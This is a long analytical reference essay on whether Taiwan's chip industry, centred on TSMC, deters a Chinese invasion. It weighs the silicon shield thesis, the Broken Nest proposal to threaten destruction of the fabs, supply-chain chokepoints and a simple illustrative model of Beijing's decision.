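# Silicon shield and broken nest: does Taiwan's chip industry deter a Chinese attack?

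## Taiwan's chip industry and the logic of deterrence

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people off the coast of China. Its factories make most of the world's advanced computer chips, including nearly all of those that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The People's Republic of China claims the island and has never renounced the use of force to take it. In 2000 the journalist Craig Addison argued that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chip and computer industry protects the island from attack, a thesis known as the silicon shield. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the journal of the US Army War College, made the harsher proposal that Taiwan should stand ready to destroy its chip plants in an invasion, so that conquest would do China more harm than good. Both arguments are about how Beijing weighs an attack, and both depend heavily on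 a single company.

### What TSMC makes

Morris Chang, an engineer who had spent decades at Texas Instruments, founded Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in 1987. By then a state research institute had licensed chip-making technology from the American firm RCA and trained a generation of engineers. TSMC is a pure-play foundry, meaning that it only makes chips that other firms design. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, calls this choice transformative, because American and European designers could hand over their blueprints without helping a competitor.

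TSMC's share depends on which chips one counts. The company took 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* gives it 75 percent in the third quarter, against 6 percent for Samsung and 5 percent for the Chinese foundry SMIC. Both figures include older chips. The usual figure is higher for leading-edge chips, which are made with the most advanced processes in commercial use. Klingler-Vidra gave more than 90 percent in April 2026, and Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts Taiwan's share of the advanced logic chips that AI needs at about 90 percent.

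The 90 percent figure needs some care because Klingler-Vidra does not say which generations of chipmaking process it covers. Chipmakers label these generations in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, a survey of the industry by Taiwan's representative in Singapore, cites a TrendForce forecast for the end of 2025 that gave TSMC only 69 percent of advanced capacity, with Samsung at 21 percent and Intel at 10. But TrendForce counts everything from 16nm down, including processes about ten years old. TSMC was not first to market with the newest generation. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2nm devices on sale in early 2026, while TSMC's first was still months away. TSMC's advantage is volume. TSMC (2026) reported that processes of 7nm and finer brought in 77 percent of its second-quarter revenue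 from wafers, the silicon discs on which a chip factory, or fab, builds its chips.

AI chips, which are processors specialized for doing enormous numbers of calculations in parallel, belong almost entirely to this leading edge. Nearly the whole world supply passes through TSMC, whether the designer is Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. These firms mostly own no fabs. Making such chips means working at a scale close to that of single atoms, and the designers have preferred to buy that skill rather than copy it. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* also points to packaging, in which TSMC joins the processor to stacks of fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Newcomers use TSMC too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China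 AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* records that OpenAI went to TSMC for Jalapeño, its first in-house chip. The main exception is the Chinese firm Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under US export controls and builds its chips through a separate supply chain. Epoch AI puts Huawei at roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025.

### What the fabs need from abroad

TSMC's fabs would stop without suppliers in half a dozen countries. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, trace design software and intellectual property to the United States, South Korea and Europe; lithography machines to the Netherlands and Japan; and raw materials to Ukraine and China itself. Japan also supplies specialty chemicals, including photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that take the circuit pattern. American firms sell Taiwan the tools that deposit thin films on wafers and etch them. Tung puts Taiwan's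 imports of US chip-making equipment at more than $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025.

The clearest case is ASML, a Dutch company. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on a wafer with light, and finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. Fabs print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes the machines that do this. An EUV machine can weigh 165 tons, and it needs spare parts, software and specialist maintenance for as long as it runs. Only ASML can provide much of this. A chokepoint is a step that one or a few suppliers control and that nobody can replace quickly. ASML is a chokepoint for TSMC, which is itself a chokepoint for the designers of AI chips.

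This dependence reduces what an invader could gain. Pham and Scholten argue that if TSMC could make leading-edge chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, the incentives would favor an invasion, since China could seize the fabs, run them and jump to the technological frontier. As things stand, even if China captured the fabs intact, it could not keep them running for long once the suppliers cut it off. This assumes that the Dutch, Japanese and American governments would stop deliveries, which seems likely in a war over Taiwan. The argument is weaker for older chips, which fabs can make without EUV.

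### The dispute over Taiwan

The dispute dates from 1949, when the Communists won the Chinese civil war on the mainland and the defeated Nationalist government withdrew to Taiwan. The People's Republic has never governed the island but regards it as territory to recover. The United States recognized Beijing in 1979 and has no formal alliance with Taiwan, though it sells the island weapons. McKinney and Harris (2024) sum up Washington's policy since the 1970s as promoting stability across the strait and opposing the use of force. Washington has also maintained "strategic ambiguity" about whether American forces would fight for Taiwan, which is meant to discourage both a Chinese attack and a Taiwanese declaration of independence. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's leader Xi Jinping warned of conflict if Washington mishandled "the Taiwan question," the Council on Foreign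 Relations reports.

### Denial, punishment and the cost of restraint

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act. Brookings (2022), a Washington think tank, traces two general forms of it to Cold War theorists. Deterrence by denial means making an attack likely to fail, on the reasoning that a rational government will not start a war it expects to gain nothing from. For Taiwan this has mostly meant the US Navy. Harry Truman put the Seventh Fleet in the strait in June 1950, and Bill Clinton sent two carrier groups to the region in 1996. Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm that would outweigh the gains even if the attacker wins, for example by imposing sanctions, striking its territory or destroying whatever it came to take.

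McKinney and Harris think deterrence by denial is weakening. In their 2021 article, they judge that China's armed forces could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened. They also report that a Chinese analyst told them the military aims to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expects the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. This claim is thinly supported, since it comes from one unnamed analyst with connections in the Chinese navy. Roger Cliff (2022), in *Broken Nest*, a War College podcast named after the article, rejects the judgment that China could probably overrun Taiwan. Cliff, who studies China's military at the college, had concluded in a 2015 analysis that China could not conquer the island in the near term. That analysis is more than ten years old, and the military balance has changed since.

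Deterrence also depends on what Beijing believes it loses by leaving Taiwan's status unresolved, which McKinney and Harris call the cost of restraint. If Chinese leaders think that time is on their side, this cost is low. McKinney and Harris argue that it has risen because people in Taiwan identify less and less with the mainland and the Nationalist Party has declined. Leaders who give up on peaceful unification may see force as the only option left. US rhetoric matters too. In ChinaTalk's *Deterring a Taiwan Invasion (Pt. II)*, Harris points to US politicians who describe Taiwan as a democratic outpost essential to the defense of the region.

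Cliff summarizes a reply to the article in which Eric Chan of the US Air Force doubts that Beijing has more and more to lose by waiting. Polls in Taiwan consistently find that a vast majority favor the island's present ambiguous status, so Chan thinks Beijing loses almost nothing by holding back. The polls are good evidence of what people in Taiwan want, but the loss depends on what Beijing believes, and they are at best indirect evidence of that.

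### A simple model of Beijing's choice

Cliff's podcast has the plainest account of the decision that McKinney and Harris have in mind. Beijing can use force or refrain. If it refrains, the dispute drags on and Beijing bears the cost of restraint. If it attacks and fails, Taiwan remains separate and China has a lost war to pay for. If it attacks and succeeds, it gains Taiwan, less the costs of the war. Cliff puts all this in words. The formula below is this reference's own illustration of it. Beijing attacks if

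pV − (1 − p)F − W − S − qD > −R

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the conquest succeeds | 0.7 |
| V | value of unification to Beijing | 100 |
| F | penalty for failure | 60 |
| W | cost of the war | 40 |
| S | loss of chips that the war causes anyway | 10 |
| D | extra loss from deliberate destruction of the fabs | 0 |
| q | chance that someone carries out the destruction | any value, since D is 0 |
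| R | cost of restraint | 5 |

The left side is the expected result of attacking, and the right side is the result of holding back. S and D are separate because a war would interrupt the chip supply even if nobody deliberately wrecked a fab, so a threat to wreck the fabs can add only the further loss. D is multiplied by q because a deterrent depends on both its severity and the likelihood that someone will carry it out, a general point made by Defense Priorities, another think tank. Here China bears W, S and qD whether it wins or loses. This is a simplification for D, since Taiwan might well spare its fabs if it were winning.

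The baseline numbers are invented to show the logic and are not estimates. The chance of unification is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70. Subtracting 0.3 × 60 = 18 for the risk of failure, 40 for the war and 10 for the lost chips leaves 2. Restraint is worth −5, so Beijing attacks, by a margin of 7. It would still attack if attacking were worth −4, because a government may start a war expecting to end up worse off than today if it expects waiting to be even worse.

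Denial lowers p, the chance of success, which both shrinks the expected prize and raises the expected penalty. If p falls from 0.7 to 0.65, attacking yields −6 and Beijing holds back. Punishment would have to add more than 7 to the costs of attacking to have the same effect. Reassurance, which lowers R, cannot deter an attack alone at these values, because even with R at zero, attacking yields 2 and restraint yields 0.

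A single policy can also change two terms at once. Suppose an American military build-up cuts p to 0.65, but Beijing reads it as support for Taiwan's permanent separation and R rises from 5 to 7. Attacking still yields −6, but restraint now yields −7, so Beijing attacks. McKinney and Harris pair new threats with reassurance for a similar reason.

Cliff objects that reasoning of this kind treats Beijing as a single rational actor. Governments are groups, and Cliff cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a few modest conditions and always give a consistent result. Cliff also argues that China's leaders have shown they will damage the country to stay in power. Their legitimacy rests on rising living standards and on restoring China's standing in the world, and recovering Taiwan is central to the second. They would accept almost any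 damage to avoid losing the island permanently. Some of this fits into the formula if V, F and R stand for gains and losses to the leadership rather than to the country, with R rising sharply once Taiwan seems about to be lost permanently. The point about groups is harder to fit in, because a divided leadership may have no single V or p.

Cliff's other objection concerns V itself. Cliff argued in 2022 that China already had nearly all the material benefits of unification, since people traveled freely across the strait and trade and investment were almost unrestricted. China could not base troops on the island, but Beijing had promised not to do so if Taiwan accepted unification voluntarily. The remaining benefits were almost entirely symbolic, including a place in history for the leader who achieved unification. The Council on Foreign Relations likewise holds that Beijing's interest in Taiwan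 is independent of any economic gain. Nobody outside the leadership can put a figure on these symbolic benefits, yet the result depends heavily on that figure. With V at 90 and the other values unchanged, attacking yields −5 and Beijing is indifferent. With V at 120, attacking yields 16, and a deterrent would have to add more than 21 in costs, three times as much as in the baseline. The formula can therefore show which way a given threat pushes, but not how large a threat would be enough.

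## The silicon shield: dependence as protection

### Addison's argument

Craig Addison set out the thesis in a newspaper column, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000), a year before publishing a book on it. Addison noted that Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan, and argued that a Chinese attack would cut off much of the world's supply of computers and networking equipment. It would also wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies in the United States, Japan and Europe. The argument covered several Taiwanese firms, including TSMC and the computer makers Acer and Quanta.

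In 2001, the thesis did not yet rest on a near-monopoly of leading-edge chips. Introducing the book *Silicon Shield* in the Taipei Times that May, Addison ranked Taiwan fourth in the world in semiconductors, and third in hardware only when counting what Taiwanese companies made in China. But he also described an early form of today's dependence, in which more than 300 American chip designers without fabs got over half their wafers from Taiwanese foundries such as TSMC.

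Most of the damage Addison described would fall on companies outside China, such as IBM, Dell and Cisco, so Taiwan's protection came mainly from how those companies' governments would respond. Addison argued that the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 fought mainly to protect the supply of Kuwaiti oil, and that the United States would similarly fight for its supply of computer hardware. The United States would need support from Japan, which had its own stake because its makers of chips and notebook computers subcontracted much of their production to Taiwan.

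In 2000 Addison called American intervention "highly probable." By May 2001 he was calling it "certain," because President George W. Bush had just said that the US military would protect Taiwan. Addison suggested that Bush might have recognized how much the American and Taiwanese technology industries needed each other, but offered no evidence that this was why Bush made the statement.

The argument that China would ruin itself became more prominent later. Addison's documentary, *Silicon Shield: Two Chinas, One World*, presented the two economies as so closely tied that an attack would be suicidal for China, according to a 2009 review in the Taipei Times. Andy Grove of the American chipmaker Intel had called this "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction."

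The film also suggests that the shield has already worked once. China test-fired missiles in the strait in 1995 and 1996, before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, and Addison implies that Beijing stopped short of invasion after weighing the economic consequences. But Lee Teng-hui, then Taiwan's president, says in the film that China's military was pressing Jiang Zemin, the country's new president, to send Taiwan a message, and that Beijing never intended to attack. If Lee is right, there was no invasion for the shield to prevent. William Perry, then the US defense secretary, says that the shield raises the stakes but is not an absolute deterrent. Addison interviewed none of the Chinese decision-makers, who could have said whether chips affected their decision.

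Addison's 2022 update, *Silicon Shield 2025*, had newer statistics, but the Taipei Times reviewer found little in it about Xi Jinping or the US-China trade war, and still nothing from Beijing. By then the idea had spread well beyond Addison. In the week of that review, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" and cause great economic turmoil on both sides. According to *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026), Taiwan is now betting on drone swarms as well as advanced chips to deter Beijing.

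### Chip losses and foreign intervention in the model

In the model of Beijing's choice, harm to China's own economy and foreign intervention affect different variables. The economic harm raises S, the loss of chips that a war causes anyway. Raising S from 10 to 20 lowers the expected result of attacking from 2 to −8. Restraint is worth −5, so Beijing holds back. Intervention by the United States and Japan lowers p, the chance that the conquest succeeds. Lowering p from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the expected result of attacking to −14, so intervention also deters an attack, even before counting the added losses from fighting American forces.

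S depends on how much China needs from Taiwan, so it would fall if China learned to make its own advanced chips. The change in p depends on how much the United States and Japan need from Taiwan, and on whether they would go to war for it. If the United States learned to make its own advanced chips, Beijing would have less reason to expect American intervention.

### Would Beijing accept the loss?

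In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (2023), David Sacks (not the investor of the same name) accepts that Taiwan's dominance in chips helps deter China by making an attack more damaging to its economy. At the time, China met only about 16 percent of its own demand for chips and imported more than $400 billion worth. But Beijing wanted Taiwan before the chip industry existed, and Sacks thinks it cares more about keeping unification possible than about the economic damage. If Taiwan formally declared independence, China would almost certainly attack regardless of the damage.

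In the model, such a declaration raises R, Beijing's loss from holding back. With S at 20, attacking is worth −8, so Beijing attacks once it would lose more than 8 by holding back. A stronger desire for unification has a similar effect. If V is 120 rather than 100, attacking yields 6 even with the higher chip losses. Sacks's example shows that the shield has a limit, but it is an extreme case. It is less informative about the usual situation, in which Taiwan keeps its present status and Beijing is deciding whether to go on waiting. In that situation, the added chip losses might be enough to keep Beijing from attacking.

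Eric Chan, the US Air Force analyst who doubts that waiting hurts Beijing much, is more dismissive of the silicon shield in the Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC*, written soon after McKinney and Harris's 2021 article. Chan argues that the Communist Party needs a thriving technology sector for its plan to restore national greatness by 2049, but can survive without one. Xi has already accepted significant economic costs to tighten the Party's control. Chan thinks that only a threat to the Party's survival would deter an invasion, and that a halt in TSMC's shipments doesn't threaten its survival.

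The costs Xi had accepted by then were much smaller than those of a war over Taiwan, which Sacks expects to cause a worldwide depression. A loss that would not deter an attack alone can still tip a close decision against attacking. Chan's conclusion holds only if the decision is not close, and no one outside the Chinese leadership can know that.

Chan would rather use TSMC against gray-zone tactics, the strategists' term for the pressure short of war that China often puts on Taiwan. For example, Chinese fishing boats and dredgers swarm around Taiwan's Matsu islands, and Chinese military aircraft enter Taiwan's air defense identification zone. Taiwan has tried to intercept the aircraft each time, which has greatly increased its air force's costs. Chan proposes economic retaliation for which Taipei could deny responsibility. In 2021 TSMC announced a $2.8 billion investment to double its capacity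 for 28nm car chips in the Chinese city of Nanjing, and Taipei could unofficially slow this down. It could also delay or refuse chip exports to China, which would do far more damage. Chan calls this use of TSMC a "silicon dagger."

Beijing gains much less from another air incursion than from unification, so even the modest penalty proposed could outweigh the gain. But the threat is probably weaker than it was. Chan noted even then that Chinese chipmakers were concentrating on 28nm chips and might create a glut. Since 2022, US export controls have also cut China off from many of the advanced chips that Taiwan could otherwise threaten to withhold. And Taipei would have to persuade a private company to let down Chinese customers, who at the time accounted for 20 percent of its sales.

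### Would Washington fight for chips?

Addison's comparison with Kuwait only partly supports the thesis. The world's need for oil may have led the United States to go to war, but it did not deter Iraq from invading. Addison wrote in 2001 that Saddam Hussein had wrongly concluded that Western nations would not interfere. In the model, p is Beijing's estimate of its chances, and the world's need for chips lowers it only if Chinese leaders expect other governments to fight. They have more reason to doubt this than Saddam had, since China has nuclear weapons and Iraq had none. A war to save the fabs would also interrupt their supplies from the start, so intervention could at most restore chip production later.

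Some Americans reject fighting for chips altogether. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns that commercial ties could drag the United States into a war with a highly motivated nuclear power over interests that matter little to most Americans. TSMC is spending about a quarter of a trillion dollars on ten plants in the United States. Goldstein fears that these plants will give the country a larger economic stake in protecting Taiwan, even though in theory they should make it safer by reducing its dependence on foreign supplies. Goldstein also thinks the investment may come to look like a bribe. Officials in Taipei already tell American foreign policy elites that "Taiwan is indispensable."

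Goldstein's warning makes sense only if chips affect American policy. The Stimson Center expects a similar effect and welcomes it, since cooperation on AI chips could strengthen the shield by deepening the US interest in Taiwan's security. The Council on Foreign Relations wants Washington to use the American AI industry's dependence on Taiwan to make the business case for stability, both at home and with Beijing. So there is some agreement that dependence gives Washington a reason to intervene. It is much less clear that a president would act on it. Chinese leaders can also read Goldstein's argument, and the more support views like his win in Washington, the higher Beijing will rate its chances.

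### The silicon testudo

Pham and Scholten also conclude that chips help deter a war, but for a different reason. They think the volume of trade matters little. Trade did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and Russia redirected its energy exports afterwards with manageable disruption. Conquest can even be a way to secure supplies, as when Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War.

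An invader cannot run a captured leading-edge fab without TSMC's foreign suppliers, whereas it can pump captured oil. Those suppliers have chokepoints of their own. ASML's EUV machines, for example, need light sources from TRUMPF and optics from Zeiss, both German companies. Pham and Scholten call this arrangement a "silicon testudo," after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields.

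Suppose that in the model, working fabs would be worth 20 to China. If TSMC were self-sufficient, V would rise from 100 to 120, and the expected result of attacking from 2 to 16. TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers keeps V at 100, but at the baseline values an expected result of 2 is still enough for Beijing to attack. Denying China working fabs deters only a government that would go to war for them, and as Sacks points out, China's aim is older than the chip industry. To deter a government with other motives, the supply chain has to impose a loss, which it can do as long as China still buys foreign machines, software and chips that a war would cut off.

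Stopping the fabs might even benefit China. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that China could take the island and, without running a single fab, erase America's best hope of keeping its lead in AI. Chinese AI companies would suffer too, but Huawei has its own supply chain, while nearly all American AI chips come through TSMC. If Beijing cares about its position relative to the United States, idle fabs could add to V, and the foreign chokepoints would not prevent that.

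Pham and Scholten's journal article *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) uses qualitative comparative analysis to examine all international crises and whether they escalated. In this method, researchers record which conditions held in each case, such as whether two countries shared complex supply chains or only ordinary trade, and look for combinations that regularly go with a given outcome. The results suggest that complex supply chains are pacifying on the whole. A case study traces how this might work for semiconductors in relations among Taipei, Beijing and Washington.

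Unlike a regression, this method does not estimate how much a given amount of supply-chain trade reduces the risk of war, so the study gives no figure to use for S. It also covers only crises, which leaves out the disputes that never became crises, where a successful deterrent would often show up. No country has yet attacked another that held anything like TSMC's position. The study gives reasonable support to the general claim that supply chains restrain governments, but its implications for Taiwan depend mostly on the case study.

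### Expectations of future trade

Pham and Scholten discuss political scientist Dale Copeland's trade-expectations theory, which holds that interdependence promotes peace only when leaders expect their access to markets and resources to remain secure. A country that depends heavily on trade may decide to fight if it expects others to cut it off.

This can reverse the effect of the shield. With S at 20, the loss of chips deterred Beijing, because attacking was worth −8 and restraint −5. If Beijing expects Washington to cut off those chips whatever China does, it loses the same 20 by holding back, so restraint falls to −25 while attacking is still worth −8. Attacking is then better than restraint by 17, compared with 7 in the baseline, because the lost chips are no longer a reason to avoid war. China's position differs from Japan's in 1941, because Japan could hope to replace its lost oil by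 conquest, while seizing Taiwan would not give China back the chips.

Pham and Scholten apply similar reasoning to US export controls, which the Biden administration broadened and the Netherlands and Japan joined under American pressure. The controls force China to replace foreign technology in peacetime, so it has less to lose from a later war. Moving chip production to the United States could also weaken the deterrent, since a country that can supply itself is less willing to defend Taiwan. This is nearly the opposite of Goldstein's prediction. Both could be right at different times, if American plants strengthen ties between the United States and Taiwan while they still rely on Taiwanese production and weaken those ties once they can replace it. Pham and Scholten accept a TSMC fab in Arizona, which leaves the wider network spread across allied countries, but they object to rebuilding the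 whole chain in the United States.

They recommend narrower controls, limited to technologies with direct military uses, with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. Copeland's theory also supports this, because Beijing could then expect trade to resume. US policy has been erratic. The Trump administration lifted restrictions on chip design software in July 2025 and moved Nvidia's H200, an AI chip, to case-by-case review in January 2026. It has since cleared sales of the H200 to around ten Chinese companies. These sales give China something to lose again, but after so many reversals Beijing has little reason to expect them to continue.

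Pham and Scholten acknowledge that export controls buy time by keeping advanced chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance systems. They still prefer interdependence because they assume the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over the short and long term. They admit that someone who expects the danger to be high now and low later might prefer the technological edge. But if Copeland is right, the controls themselves affect when the danger comes, because China has less reason to wait when it expects permanent exclusion.

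## The broken nest: threatening to destroy TSMC

The silicon shield argument assumes that a war would damage Taiwan's chip production as a side effect. McKinney and Harris want Taiwan to threaten to do the damage itself. They describe this, in a Taiwan News reply to Taiwanese critics, as threatening certain "destruction" instead of incidental "disruption."

### The 2021 proposal

McKinney and Harris doubt that more American forces could restore deterrence by denial. Clinton sent Beijing a clear message by deploying carriers in 1996, but the deployment also convinced Beijing to invest heavily in anti-ship missiles. A new build-up would probably lead to an arms race that the United States could not easily win. McKinney and Harris also don't want Washington to threaten a wider war. Beijing has reason to doubt that Washington would fight one, because it would be ruinous even for the winner.

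McKinney and Harris look instead for punishments that don't require American forces to fight. Their strategy is named after a Chinese proverb, "Beneath a broken nest, how can any egg stay whole?" It centers on a threat to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invades. They report that China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020. (Their later monograph gives 16 percent, probably because that figure includes foreign-owned plants in China.) Losing TSMC would halt China's high-tech industry in the middle of a war, and the economic damage would last for years afterwards.

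The threat fails if Beijing suspects Taipei would not follow through. McKinney and Harris therefore suggest an automatic mechanism that would go off once Taiwan confirmed an invasion. Taiwan's leaders could also declare now that they will never let an adversary have the industry, which would make it harder to back down later. The United States and its allies would plan to evacuate the engineers who run the fabs and give them refuge. In an interview that December, McKinney said that a country can rebuild its machinery over time, but skilled people are the key to doing so.

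The precedent is Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its own iron ore mines if Germany invaded, and Germany never invaded. But McKinney and Harris present this threat as only one part of Sweden's strategy and offer no evidence of how much it mattered. Germany could also get the ore without invading, because neutral Sweden kept selling it. The comparison with Taiwan therefore works best when China can buy Taiwanese chips freely.

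McKinney and Harris combine the threat to TSMC with other deterrents. Taiwan would buy weapons suited to stopping an invasion, such as sea mines and truck-mounted Harpoon missiles, and prepare for civil disobedience and guerrilla war. It could aim missiles at chip plants on the mainland, including an SMIC plant in Shanghai. The United States would plan sanctions in advance, with South Korea and other allies helping to cut off chip exports to China. Washington might even signal that an invasion would free Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons. McKinney and Harris say none of these punishments would be enough alone, though together they might be.

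McKinney and Harris combine the threats with reassurance, to make restraint easier for Beijing to accept. Washington would restate that Taiwan's status is undetermined and that it has no plans to support an independent state there. It could also reduce its forces near Taiwan, but only once credible punishments were in place, since Beijing might otherwise see a chance to attack. They quote Mao Zedong telling Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would not want Taiwan back yet because it was "not wantable." They hope to make Beijing see Taiwan that way again, and McKinney thinks the package could keep the peace for about ten years.

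### When the threat changes the decision

In the model of Beijing's choice, the threat lowers the value of attacking by qD, where D is the loss from deliberate destruction and q is its likelihood. At the baseline values, where restraint is worth −5, qD has to exceed 7 to deter an attack. If D is 10 and destruction is certain, attacking is worth −8 and Beijing holds back. If Beijing sees only an even chance of destruction, attacking is worth −3 and it goes ahead.

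An uncertain threat can still deter an attack when combined with other measures. Suppose that Taiwan's preparations for guerrilla war add 4 to W, the cost of the war. Alone, they would lower the value of attacking to −2, which is still better for Beijing than restraint at −5. Combined with an even chance of losing the fabs, they lower it to −7, and Beijing holds back. If reassurance cuts R from 5 to 2, an even chance of destruction is enough without the guerrilla preparations, because attacking is worth −3 and restraint −2.

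No plausible threat to the fabs would stop a government that wanted Taiwan badly enough. If V is 200, attacking is worth 62 even when the fabs are certain to be destroyed. The threat also adds little if war would idle the fabs anyway. With D at 3, attacking is worth −1 even when the threat is certain to be carried out, and Beijing still attacks.

### How much destruction would add

Eric Chan thinks D is small. According to Cliff's summary of Chan's reply to the article, any war across the strait would do enormous damage to China's economy, and destroying the chip industries of Taiwan and the mainland would add only a little. Cliff agrees. China exports more than $600 billion worth of goods a year to the United States and Japan alone, and would probably lose that trade if it fought them. Chan also doubts that the prospect of guerrilla war would deter a government with decades of experience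 in crushing resistance. He would rather threaten to destroy the invasion force and then the rest of China's military, which Cliff considers hugely escalatory.

Harris answers a version of this objection in 19FortyFive's *How Taiwan Can Help to Deter a Chinese Invasion*. Harris argues that an invasion would show that Xi was willing to accept heavy losses, but not unlimited ones. This is a fair reply to people who say that Beijing has already "priced in" the economic damage, but it does not show that D is large.

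Cliff's comparison does not show that D is too small, either. As with the silicon shield, a minor loss could still tip a close decision, and Cliff grants that anything that makes using force worse for China helps to deter it. Much depends on how long China would go without the chips. Destroying the fabs would add years to the loss if they could otherwise restart soon after a war, but almost nothing if they could not restart anyway.

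The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that deterrence normally threatens an enemy's assets, not one's own. Destroying TSMC could hurt Taiwan more than China, and would deprive Taiwan's armed forces of chips for their missiles. The article argues that a chip embargo would be better. McKinney and Harris reply in Taiwan News that any response to an invasion would hurt people in Taiwan, and that losing the fabs would be no worse for them than a war between the United States and China. But Taiwan could suffer both if it destroyed its fabs and the United States intervened anyway.

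Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, worries more about the harm to the rest of the world, and estimates that losing TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. Harris responds that Taiwan would destroy the fabs only after China had launched a war that looked likely to succeed. He adds that a war between the United States and China would cost far more, yet mainstream American analysts are willing to threaten one.

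### Foreign suppliers as an alternative

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, David Sacks argues that Washington could disable the fabs without using force. It could bar American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from supporting a TSMC under Chinese control.

Harris questions whether governments would keep up such a cutoff. Fifteen months into the war in Ukraine, the world was still buying Russian oil and gas, and countries that badly needed Taiwanese chips might likewise decide to deal with China as the new owner. In *Deterrence Gap*, a monograph that extends the 2021 article, McKinney and Harris (2024) argue that China would also develop its own suppliers. About a tenth of Taiwan's expert chip workers had already moved to China, and Beijing could bribe or coerce many of the others.

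The same monograph estimates that China might need until the end of the 2020s or longer to recreate the supply chain for EUV lithography. Captured machines might speed this up, but China could still go years without making leading-edge chips at scale. A cutoff would therefore have much of the same effect as demolition in the early years, if governments maintained it. Demolition would matter more later, because it would leave China no working machines to study or fabs to restart.

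It could also matter before a war, if Chinese leaders overestimated what they would capture. McKinney and Harris quote Chen Wenling, chief economist at a think tank overseen by China's top economic planning agency, who said in 2022 that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. The Chinese government censored the remark, so it is weak evidence of official policy. In the model, such hopes raise V. If destruction were certain, China would forgo a prize of 20 and also suffer the loss of 10, so the value of attacking would fall from 16 to −8. McKinney and Harris write that without such a threat, the silicon shield becomes a "Silicon Magnet."

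### Taipei's refusal

Taiwan's government has rejected the idea. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, told lawmakers in October 2022 that there were no plans to disable the plants in a war. He said China might capture the "golden hen" but would not get golden eggs. Hioe reports in New Bloom, a Taiwanese online magazine, that Chiu Kuo-cheng, then defense minister, denied that the government would evacuate TSMC's engineers first in an invasion. According to Sims, in *Former Trump official claims the US would destroy TSMC plants*, TSMC also thinks its factories could be disabled much less violently.

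These denials are a serious problem for the proposal. If Beijing believes them, q is zero and the threat adds nothing, however large D is. Taipei would also have reason not to follow through. By the time it had to carry out the threat, deterrence would have failed, and destroying the fabs would leave people in Taiwan poorer without reversing the conquest. An automatic device would get around this last-minute reluctance, but a government would first have to install it, tell Beijing about it and accept the risk of an accident. McKinney and Harris acknowledge the difficulty and end their Taiwan News article by asking whether Taiwan has the willpower.

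### The American version

Some prominent Americans have suggested that the United States might destroy the fabs. Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser, said in March 2023 that America and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands," according to Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023). He compared this to Britain's attack on the French fleet after France surrendered to Nazi Germany, which killed more than 1,000 sailors. Asked whether the plants would be gone, he said, "I can't imagine they'd be intact," but he did not explicitly say that Washington had a plan to destroy them. The previous November, he had similarly warned that if China took the factories intact, it would have a monopoly over chips like OPEC's over oil, according to Army Technology's *US Won’t Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*.

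Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, caused a bigger stir that May. On a panel at the Milken Institute, he spoke of telling China that "if you invade Taiwan, we're going to blow up TSMC." He continued, "I'm just throwing that out, not because that's necessarily the best strategy," according to FTV News' *Congressman’s ‘bomb TSMC’ remarks taken out of context* (2023). The clip that spread on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, left out his statement that he did not advocate the idea. In Focus Taiwan's *Remarks about blowing up TSMC 'selectively clipped'* (2023), Moulton blames the Chinese Communist Party for the editing. His fuller remarks support the complaint that the clip was misleading, but they do not show who edited it.

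Elbridge Colby, whom Trump later chose as undersecretary of defense for policy, endorsed the idea in posts from 2023 and 2024. In the posts, which appear in DatacenterDynamics' *Trump's Undersecretary of Defense for Policy repeatedly said TSMC fabs should be destroyed*, he called disabling or destroying TSMC "table stakes" if China was taking over Taiwan and wrote that this was "not just a Taiwanese decision." Colby was out of government at the time, so the posts were not official policy.

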